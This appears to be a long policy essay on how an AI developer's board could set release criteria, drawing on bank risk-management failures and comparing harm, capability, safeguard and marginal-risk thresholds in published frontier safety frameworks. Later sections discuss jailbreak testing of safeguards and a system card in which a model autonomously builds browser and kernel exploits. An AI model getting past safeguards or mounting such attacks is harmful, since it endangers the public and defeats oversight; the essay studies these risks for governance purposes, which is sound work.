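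The Federal Reserve found that the bank also changed its assumptions to lower its measured risk of running out of cash, failed its own stress tests, and had no workable plan for raising money in a crisis (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

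The board played a different role here than at JPMorgan. Silicon Valley Bank's directors had set the risk appetite measures themselves, and the Federal Reserve found that these gave limited visibility into the bank's vulnerabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the bank also had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023. The vacancy began in the same month as the change of assumptions, so the bank lacked the person whose job was to question that change, though a chief risk officer might not have stopped it.

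Supervisors knew about the breach too. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal Federal Reserve report from the last quarter of 2021 recorded that the bank was outside its own limits for the economic value of equity. In June 2022 another report listed it among the banks with the largest unrealised losses on securities relative to their core capital, and it was larger than any bank ranked above it. The bank collapsed over a year after the first report, so an outside supervisor can tolerate a breach as well.

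### What a director could have noticed

The banks' limits failed in four ways, and each failure left a sign that a director could have spotted without being able to check the mathematics.

| What went wrong | Where it happened | The sign for a director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank tolerated a breach | Credit Suisse from July 2020, JPMorgan in early 2012, Silicon Valley Bank on and off from 2017 | The same breach in two reports running, with no reduction in the risk and no date for one |
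| The bank changed the measure | JPMorgan in January 2012, Silicon Valley Bank in April 2022 | Measured risk falls sharply while the holdings stay the same or grow |
| The bank raised the limit | JPMorgan in January 2012 | Managers ask for a higher limit while they are over the existing one |
| The risk had no adequate limit | Market concentration at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, and interest-rate and cash risks that the board's measures at Silicon Valley Bank did not show well | A business grows quickly and none of its reported figures moves closer to a limit |

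A change in how risk is measured is probably the hardest of these failures to catch, because the next report shows everything within limits. A director who looked only at breaches would have seen an improvement at JPMorgan in February 2012, while the portfolio was on its way to tripling. It helps to require every report to show the size of the underlying holdings next to the measured risk and, for several periods after any change in method, the figure under the old one. An AI developer could likewise keep running its old tests for a while after adopting new ones.

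Another difficulty with missing limits is that a report normally covers only the risks somebody has thought to measure. Directors can ask management to describe a very large loss that could happen while every reported figure stayed within its limit. At Silicon Valley Bank, a sudden rise in interest rates would have been an obvious answer. Directors can also compare how two parts of the company treat the same activity, which would have revealed that JPMorgan's investment bank limited concentrations and its Chief Investment Office did not.

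Approved limits depend on reports reaching the directors. At Credit Suisse, the usual reporting route was blocked at a committee, though there may have been another. According to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, American rules for swap dealers require the board or chief executive of the dealing unit to review quarterly reports on risk exposure. Two quarters ended between the jump in July 2020 and the default. The bank's chief financial officer was also chief executive of the two units that held the Archegos trades, but it was not publicly known who was responsible for the reports.

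The signs are also much easier to recognise afterwards. The inquiries examined banks that had suffered disasters, and breaches that come to nothing don't get that kind of scrutiny. Silicon Valley Bank was over its limits at times for five years before rising rates did it serious harm, and each uneventful year must have made the limits look more like a formality. At JPMorgan, 330 breaches in four months could have led a busy manager to think the limits were badly set. A company that believes its limits are badly set should change them through the proper process. If it ignores them instead, its staff learn that a breach has no consequences, and they will probably ignore the next serious one too.

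### Whether stronger risk management reduces risk on average

Three failures can't show whether banks do better with this kind of system than without it. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) covers the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. It uses hand-collected information on how each company organised its risk management to build an index of how strong and independent the risk function was. Companies that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

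Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each company with itself in different years from 2000 to 2008, because caution might lead companies both to appoint strong risk officers and to take less risk. This comparison removes the effect of any constant difference between companies, such as a long-standing culture of caution. A higher index was still linked to lower risk, including after they allowed for size, profitability, corporate governance, how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on performance, and the possibility that past risk had shaped later controls.

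The later version by Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, extends the period to 1995–2010. Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk (smaller losses in the worst outcomes) and a higher return on assets the next year. During the crisis, banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans and better share returns.

These methods are careful, but they can't rule out a cause that changes over time. If a new chief executive decides to take less risk and promotes the chief risk officer as part of the same policy, the index rises and risk falls without one causing the other. The results also concern listed banks, whose large losses eventually reach their shareholders, so they provide little evidence about harm to outsiders.

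The index measures the standing of the people who manage risk, for example whether the chief risk officer is among the best-paid executives. It doesn't measure risk appetite statements. This fits the Credit Suisse case, in which the limits were adequate but the people applying them were too weak or too passive. The research therefore gives an AI developer's board more reason to strengthen the position of its head of safety than to choose any particular wording for its release criteria.

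Risk appetite statements themselves would be hard to test in the same way. Supervisors expect every large bank to have one, so researchers would find few comparable banks without one. Banks also keep most of their limits confidential, so outsiders could count the statements but could seldom judge their quality.

There is also evidence about outside supervision from 2018, when Congress relaxed the rules for many large US banks, including Silicon Valley Bank. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) used data on bank holding companies from the start of 2015 to early 2020 and found that the large ones that benefited from the change became riskier and posed more danger to the financial system. The increase is easier to attribute to the change because Congress made it, not the banks, although banks had lobbied for relief and could anticipate it.

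The same banks became more profitable, their market value rose, and their compliance costs fell. Their directors may have been content with the extra risk, since shareholders gained while the wider financial system bore part of the danger. A risk appetite statement can't correct for that, because it records how much risk the company wants to take. The finding matters for AI developers, whose boards would set criteria with much less outside supervision than these banks had even after 2018.

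### The objection that risk appetite is a flawed idea

Some critics think the method fails because the concept behind it is wrong. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure that led to the financial crisis. He was criticising enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of a company's risks within a single framework.

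Eight to Late (2012), a blog about management, compares the approach Power criticises to a thermostat. The company sets an acceptable level of risk, measures its actual risk and takes corrective action whenever the measurement exceeds that level. Power thinks a company's risk appetite emerges from a continuing process inside the organisation that involves "values as much as metrics", rather than existing in advance. He also objects that the approach deals poorly with the way firms depend on one another, and that the security it provides holds only in certain states of the world and is at worst an illusion.

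Silicon Valley Bank fits this description well. Its managers had a dial, and when the reading was too high they adjusted the thermometer.

Norman Marks, a former head of internal audit who writes about risk management, doubts that anyone can meaningfully add up a company's many different risks, each with a range of possible outcomes, into one amount. He also argues that managers take risks to gain something, so a limit on risk alone doesn't help them judge whether a particular decision is worth it. Marshall (2018) argues in *A futility, perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite* that once a metaphor such as "appetite" dominates how managers talk, people tend to accept the reasoning that comes with it without examining it.

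A limit can be useful even if the theory behind it is poor. Archegos breached its scenario limit at Credit Suisse in July 2020, about eight months before it defaulted. The breach was enough to show that someone more senior needed to make a decision about the client, and the bank could have acted on it without settling what its true risk appetite was, or whether it had one. Paul, Weiss recommended that the bank enforce its limits and re-examine its appetite for this type of risk, without suggesting that it abandon either.

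The reply also answers part of Marks's complaint, because a limit determines when a manager may no longer decide alone, even though it can't show whether a trade is worth making. Under the principles that the Financial Stability Board published four years after Power's essay, banks should include qualitative statements alongside the numbers, and directors should question managers about both. This goes some way towards the process Power wanted, though a bank can comply on paper and still manage risk like a thermostat, only correcting departures from a set target.

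The criticism is still a strong objection to a single total. An AI developer has even less basis than Wexcombe for adding up its risks, such as those of a cyberattack and a biological weapon. Its board can leave out the total and still approve separate criteria that stop a release, or send it to someone with more authority, when a model fails any one of them.

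## Choosing what to limit: harm, capability, safeguards or added risk

A board that approves separate criteria for separate risks still has to decide what each criterion will measure. Banks mostly measure money lost, but for an AI model a board could measure at least four things. The invented criteria below apply each measure to the same danger, a cyberattack on essential infrastructure.

| What the board limits | An invented criterion | What staff have to measure |
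| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | On average, the model may lead to no more than one attack in a thousand years that does over $1 billion of damage | How often people try, how often they succeed because of the model, and what the damage costs |
| Capability | The model can't take over a simulated company network without human help | The model's results on a set of test networks |
| Safeguards | Skilled testers get past the safeguards in no more than 0.5% of attempts | The testers' success rate |
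| Added (marginal) risk | The model gives attackers no more help than models already on the market | The model's abilities and safeguards, and those of its competitors |

The harm criterion is closest to what directors care about, but nobody can check it by running a test. Staff can test capability and safeguards, but a model could pass either test and still do a lot of damage.

### Likelihood and severity of harm

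A risk threshold is the maximum allowed probability of a harm of a given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from industries that already use such thresholds.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
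| US rocket launches | Harm from debris, toxic release and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for a thousand deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI developer's board can't just look up the right number. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few worked them out by comparing costs and benefits. Shipping regulators tried to do so by applying aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths and measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits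 such as scientific advances.

How strict a limit is also depends on what it covers. American rocket launches used to have three limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. A board that writes a harm ceiling therefore has to say which harms count, over what period, and how directly the model must have caused them. A twelve-month period would fit the business calendar but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

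Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in limiting harm directly. It avoids a problem with capability tests, which can end up measuring an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company can also express cyber and biological risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same standard. And if it sets the ceiling before estimating the risk, it can't simply declare whatever estimate it gets acceptable.

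A developer can still adjust its risk estimate, as JPMorgan did when it changed its value-at-risk model. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the final result.

Their main worry is that the estimates are not good enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to build a weapon.

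Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to attacks such as ransomware against small businesses, for which there is a historical record. There is no such record for a model escaping human control. *CENTRY* (2026) goes furthest in quantifying risk. It defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, gives each component of a system a share of a "risk budget", and updates the estimate while the system is running. Wexcombe divides its $500 million in a similar way, but a bank can compare its estimates with actual losses every year.

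Developers have mostly avoided stating a harm ceiling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

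Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13% for setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, and the other nine companies scored lower. Most companies describe in words what they want to prevent, and eight of the twelve scored at least 25% for that. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found no company that combined severity with probability, and almost no explanation of how any company had set its tolerance.

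The percentages depend on the scorers' judgement and measure companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy version it replaced in February 2026. The absence of probabilities is stronger evidence than the scores because anyone can check the documents for them. In banking terms, these companies have named the losses they fear but not how often they would accept one, such as every ten years or every ten thousand.

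### Model capability

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a particular model. They do not yet want companies to base release decisions mainly on harm estimates.

A risk model links the two by tracing the steps from an AI system's capabilities to the harm that might result. For biological weapons, the company would estimate the expected harm from an AI model that could give a novice usable instructions, and from one that could only summarise textbooks. The capability threshold belongs at the level where expected harm would exceed the ceiling without added safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide what equipment and procedures to require of every plant.

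Koessler and colleagues prefer, for now, to limit capability as a substitute for harm, because the results of capability tests are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. They would let harm estimates inform a decision without determining it. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its own harm estimates suggest is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability is very beneficial.

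That last exception would worry a board, since managers who want to launch can usually find a reason to distrust an estimate. But Koessler and colleagues also suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige the company to run more thorough tests or to notify the board, which might have a veto. The company could then use the harm estimate like Wexcombe's warning level, to determine who must review a release, even when the estimate is too unreliable to block one.

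Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, are more critical of the substitute, capability thresholds, which most developers use as their acceptance criteria (the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable). They say these thresholds mainly show that a harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who wants to cause it. This makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because the company hasn't tied them to a particular accident or attack. Capability tests also reveal little about discrimination and other harms to people's rights.

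For example, a test of capability alone would give Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same result, although only verified organisations can use Mythos. Koessler and colleagues point out that ignoring the likelihood of harm can also make a threshold too strict if the people who might misuse a model have no access to it.

Some laws rely on an even less direct substitute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues would use this only to pick out models that need closer examination.

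### What the European code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) combines capability and harm. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can follow it to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Its drafters assumed that its safety and security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

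For each serious risk it identifies, a company must define tiers by what a model can do, and it may add other measures, including estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company therefore always has a next tier that it defined before any of its models reached it. For some risks outside a specified list, it may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

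The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out everything it can do, and users may get around the safeguards. This margin is stricter than a bank's warning level. Wexcombe's traders may go on buying bonds after they pass $120 million, but a developer must treat the lower value as the limit. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often lack these margins.

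If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must make it acceptable before going ahead. It has to add safeguards and assess the risk again, and it may need to withhold, restrict or recall the model. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it can use a rating such as "moderate" instead of a percentage or an amount in euros.

Another provision in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, and to update its report to the EU's AI Office if one of them occurs. Any board could usefully add this to its criteria by asking for the same list with every release, so that it knows which conditions should lead it to review its approval.

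The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, companies choose that level themselves, though they must do so before a launch and can't adjust it to suit the model they want to release. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects to leaving the choice to companies. It notes that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and argues that government, universities and civil society should help set the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them.

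This objection is hard to answer, because the public would bear most of the harm. But until a regulator sets a level, someone inside the company will set it, if only by approving a release. It is better for directors to set it openly than for a launch team to set it without noticing.

### Strength of safeguards

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the decision to release it depends on whether its safeguards are good enough. A board could set a target for its safeguards directly, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

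In the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, no company's framework scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI scored 75% for describing its aims in words. It aims to detect harmful use, limit some abilities to vetted users, and make its models resist jailbreaks. Meta, which aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them, scored 10%.

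A target also needs a justification, because 1% could be far too strict or far too lax. One way to justify a target is to set the maximum acceptable harm and work backwards from it. All numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose people make 20 serious attempts a year to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and they get past the safeguards 5% of the time. When they do, the model raises their chance of carrying out the attack by 1 percentage point, say from 2% to 3%. The expected number of additional attacks is 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or an average of one every hundred years.

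The board has set a ceiling of 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. If nothing else changes, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards has to fall from 5% to 0.5%, because 20 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.001. The board can approve 0.5% as a release criterion, and the people who test the safeguards don't have to predict attacks.

The 1 percentage point figure is the weak point, because there have been too few attacks of this kind to say how much a model helps. Experts could reasonably disagree about it.

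| Added chance of success | Expected attacks a year with the 5% rate | Rate needed to meet the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 | 5% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 10 percentage points | 0.1 | 0.05% |

The required safeguards scale with the estimate of harm, which varies a hundredfold. The company can release the model as it is with 0.1 points, but with 10 points it has to make its safeguards a hundred times better.

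The calculation is still worth doing because it shows directors which assumption the result depends on most, just as Wexcombe's directors can see that their $500 million depends on a 3% default rate. The board can approve that assumption together with the target, choosing a cautious figure and stating what evidence would change it. That evidence could come from an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with and without a model's help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends such studies for setting capability thresholds. If a study suggested that the model adds much less risk than the board had assumed, the board could relax the target and the reason would be on record.

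The target should define what counts as an attempt. Suppose testers find that 0.5% of prompts succeed. If each prompt's chance is independent, an attacker who sends 100 prompts has a 39% chance of getting at least one answer. In the example, an attempt means a whole campaign by one person or group, so the test has to measure success per campaign.

Testers also need to make enough attempts. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 0.5%, they would need about 600 attempts with no successes, or about 950 with one. A target of 0.05% would require about 6,000 attempts with no successes. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. The second assumption is doubtful for the most dangerous attackers.

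Limits from other industries would be harder still to meet. If each attack killed 1,000 people, the invented ceiling of 0.001 a year would be ten times the level that Britain considers unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances. To meet the level Britain accepts, one in a million, the safeguards could let through only one campaign in 200,000. Nobody could verify that by testing alone. A board that wants such a low ceiling would also need other protection, such as restricting access to vetted users so that fewer people can try.

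### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline without it. The example above used marginal risk, counting only the attacks that the model made possible. Koessler and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is usually the right approach when AI makes an existing danger worse. They add that a company should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

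Most of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several in use: what people can do unaided, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues list this inconsistency as an open problem for the field, because two companies can both report a small marginal risk while measuring it against different baselines.

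Competitors' models are the most contentious baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to them explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, would announce the change, and would still protect its model better than the other developer does.

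A sensible argument for this is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking them at one company may inconvenience its customers without making anyone safer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to models whose weights anyone can download, and considers the added risk minimal when a model merely repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also warns that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The European code allows such a comparison in one case, exempting a company from protecting a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

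A limit on added risk can let risk accumulate if its baseline moves with each release. Suppose a board allows each new model to add at most 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, compared with the best model already available. If companies release ten models in a row that each add 1 point, all ten pass. Attackers' chance of success is then 10 points higher than before the first release, and the safeguards need to be a hundred times better than the original 5%. If the board had instead allowed at most 3 points above attackers' chance of success in 2023, the fourth model would have failed.

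*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar point and asks developers to say whether their baseline includes current AI systems or only the technology of a few years ago.

Williams and colleagues raise practical objections too. A company can't easily tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work, since some safeguards are invisible from outside. It could wrongly conclude that a competitor is careless and weaken its own safeguards in response. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds harm even when the first is just as bad. Attackers may also be able to combine two models to do something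 that neither could do alone.

European transport regulators also use a comparative rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That rule stops standards from falling because it compares new systems with good existing practice, whereas comparing a model with the least protected competitor lets them fall. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

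The argument from competitors is strongest for theft and deliberate misuse, where an attacker needs only one source of help, but weak for accidents. Standing release criteria should therefore use a baseline with a fixed date. If managers want to rely on what competitors have done, they can ask the board for an exception, as Anthropic's policy already requires in some cases.

### Adding up risks without a common unit

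Wexcombe's board can add $190 million of lending risk to $130 million of trading risk because both are measured in dollars. An AI developer's risks include economic damage from cyberattacks, deaths from biological weapons, loss of public trust, and violations of privacy or other rights. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers mostly judge these risks one at a time and say little or nothing about how to combine them. The European code requires a judgement on overall risk but doesn't provide a common unit for measuring it.

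Deaths and money can in principle be measured in the same unit, and some companies have come close to setting an exchange rate between them. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, xAI set a threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage. If the two outcomes are equally bad, each death counts for $10 million. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which implies roughly $100 million per person. Neither company presented these figures as the price of a life, but a board that used one to add up its risks could reach a very different total from a board that used the other.

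The lack of a unit for adding up risks matters less than it seems for most release decisions, because a board doesn't need a total if a model must pass every criterion separately. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, but a board can settle the question by writing that rule into its risk appetite statement.

A board can calculate a total across risks by counting events instead of damage. Suppose it defines a severe event for each of four risks and allows each model 0.001 such events a year per risk. The expected number of severe events from one model is then at most 0.004 a year. This total is crude because it counts a blackout and an epidemic as one event each, but directors can understand it and decide whether to accept it.

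The same calculation also shows that a ceiling on each model does not cap the company's total risk. If the company keeps eleven such models on the market, the combined ceiling rises to 0.044 events a year, or about one every 23 years, although each model meets its criteria. The true figure would probably be lower, because customers and attackers move from old models to new ones. A board can set a ceiling for all the company's released models together and require each new release to fit within what remains.

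Counting events misses harm that builds up gradually. Discrimination or a slow loss of trust may never produce a single event that crosses the threshold. The board would need separate indicators for these harms, like Wexcombe's forty upheld complaints about misleading sales.

The lack of a common unit matters most when managers want to trade one risk against another. At Wexcombe, executives can give the trading desk some of the lending business's unused limit because the board has already agreed to the total. Established risk management also allows a company to accept more of one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. An AI developer might want to release a model that helps defenders find software flaws but also gives slightly more help with biology than the criteria allow. Nobody has decided how much computer security would have to improve to make up for a greater chance of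 an epidemic. The criteria should therefore forbid managers to offset one kind of harm against another, and require them to take any proposal to do so to the board.

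## Whether current thresholds are precise enough to apply without the board

Anthropic and OpenAI have published capability thresholds, and a board could adopt one as a release criterion without drafting anything. Management could then apply it without the board only if the wording makes clear whether a model has crossed the threshold. The wording is precise enough if two qualified people who don't work for the developer would reach the same answer from the same evidence without conferring.

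The three thresholds examined here were in force in early December 2026. They concern weapons of known types, the automation of AI research, and cyberattacks on well-defended systems.

### Help with known chemical and biological weapons

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) includes a threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, such a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

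| Phrase | Would two outsiders agree? | What they could disagree about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "individuals or groups" | Mostly | Whether a group can have five members or fifty |
| "basic technical backgrounds" | Mostly | Anthropic gives undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example, but a microbiologist starts far ahead of a civil engineer |
| "significantly help" | No | How much help is significant, and compared with what |
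| "create/obtain and deploy" | Partly | Whether the model must help with every step or only the hardest one |
| "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No | How many deaths are catastrophic, and how likely they must be |

"Significantly" is the hardest term to apply, because evidence alone can't determine what it means. Suppose researchers established beyond doubt that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 3%. One assessor could correctly call this a small increase of one percentage point, and another could correctly say it means 50% more successful attacks.

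Two assessors could also compare the model with different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its threshold on help for novices. Anthropic specifies no baseline for known weapons, so one assessor could use today's free chatbots and the other a 2021 search engine.

Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons. Its threshold for them covers models that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and footnotes explain that a small number could mean hundreds. The footnotes also describe the team using the model (millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates), the scale of harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse) and the baseline (the best AI models of 2023). Two outsiders could still disagree about whether a model replaces a specialist, but they would at least be considering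 the same kind of team and scale of harm. Adding similar footnotes on known weapons would take Anthropic little work.

A developer can avoid much of the argument over whether a model has crossed a threshold by protecting it as if it had. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections against known weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treats some models as having reached its biological threshold. Customers may then have to put up with safeguards that a model doesn't need. The threshold's wording matters most when management wants to release a model without the safeguards, or with weaker ones.

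### Automated AI research

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do the same work for up to $5 billion a year would qualify. Two outsiders with access to the payroll and the computing bills would probably get similar answers once they agreed how to value the employees' shares.

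The factor of 5 makes the cost half of the condition exact, but it is harder to decide whether the models could "fully substitute" for the staff. Suppose models do 95% of the work and a few people still choose which projects to pursue. A strict reader would say the models have not replaced the staff, while another might count those few people as managers and say they have. The most direct test would be to send the researchers home for several months, which no company is likely to do.

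A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress can also cross the threshold. For this to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It compares the pace of improvement with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

To explain doubling, Anthropic describes a period in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. If that period is a year, a developer that makes two years' progress in one scales up 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Simply doubling the 9 would set the bar at 18-fold, which is only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

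The threshold is even harder to reach if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose computing power still only triples in a year, because chip factories and power stations take as long to build as before. Algorithms would then have to become 27 times as efficient in that year (81 ÷ 3), which is three years of normal progress. This fits Anthropic's warning that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

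Anthropic's example is based on what goes into a model, but the threshold concerns what the model can do, and Anthropic does not name an index for measuring that. Two indices built from different tests could show different rates. Outsiders would also have to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI, and judge whether it is "plausible" that automation, more than extra staff or computing power, caused the doubling. Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

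The company had similar trouble with an earlier version of the threshold, which concerned the work of entry-level researchers. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a different threshold for speed. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A company progressing at three times its old speed could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's threshold for speed.

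OpenAI's version is easier to check, since outsiders can look up when two named models came out. But OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. After three months at five times the old speed, a developer would have made 15 months of progress before anyone could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI therefore adds an alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which staff might recognise earlier but would find harder to agree on.

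"Within a factor of 5" is the least disputable phrase in Anthropic's two thresholds. "Double the rate of progress" would be much clearer if the company named an index and a normal rate, which are technical choices that a board could approve on staff advice. Defining "significantly help" means deciding how much extra danger to the public is too much, and directors should make that decision themselves.

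### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In OpenAI's framework, a model with suitable tools reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can by itself find such flaws in many well-defended systems and build exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal.

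| Phrase | Would two outsiders agree? | What they could disagree about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Yes | Very little, because they can run the exploit and ask the software's makers whether they knew of the flaw |
| "of all severity levels" | No | Whether one exploit at each level is enough, or the model must manage it for every system |
| "many" | No | Whether three systems are many, or thirty |
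| "hardened real-world critical systems" | No | Which protections must be switched on, and whether a web browser is critical |
| "without human intervention" | Mostly | Whether choosing the target or setting up the tools counts as intervention |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" | No | Whether the strategy must be new to everyone or only to the defenders |
| "only a high level desired goal" | Mostly | How much detail the goal may contain, though the instructions are on record |

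OpenAI first applied this wording in 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave the model the source code of a browser and of an operating system's kernel, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system within 12 hours.

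Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, including zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. Someone who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that it did not, and someone who had only the results on the browser and the operating system could have asked whether two targets are "many". OpenAI took the cautious reading, but a less cautious company could have decided otherwise under the same wording.

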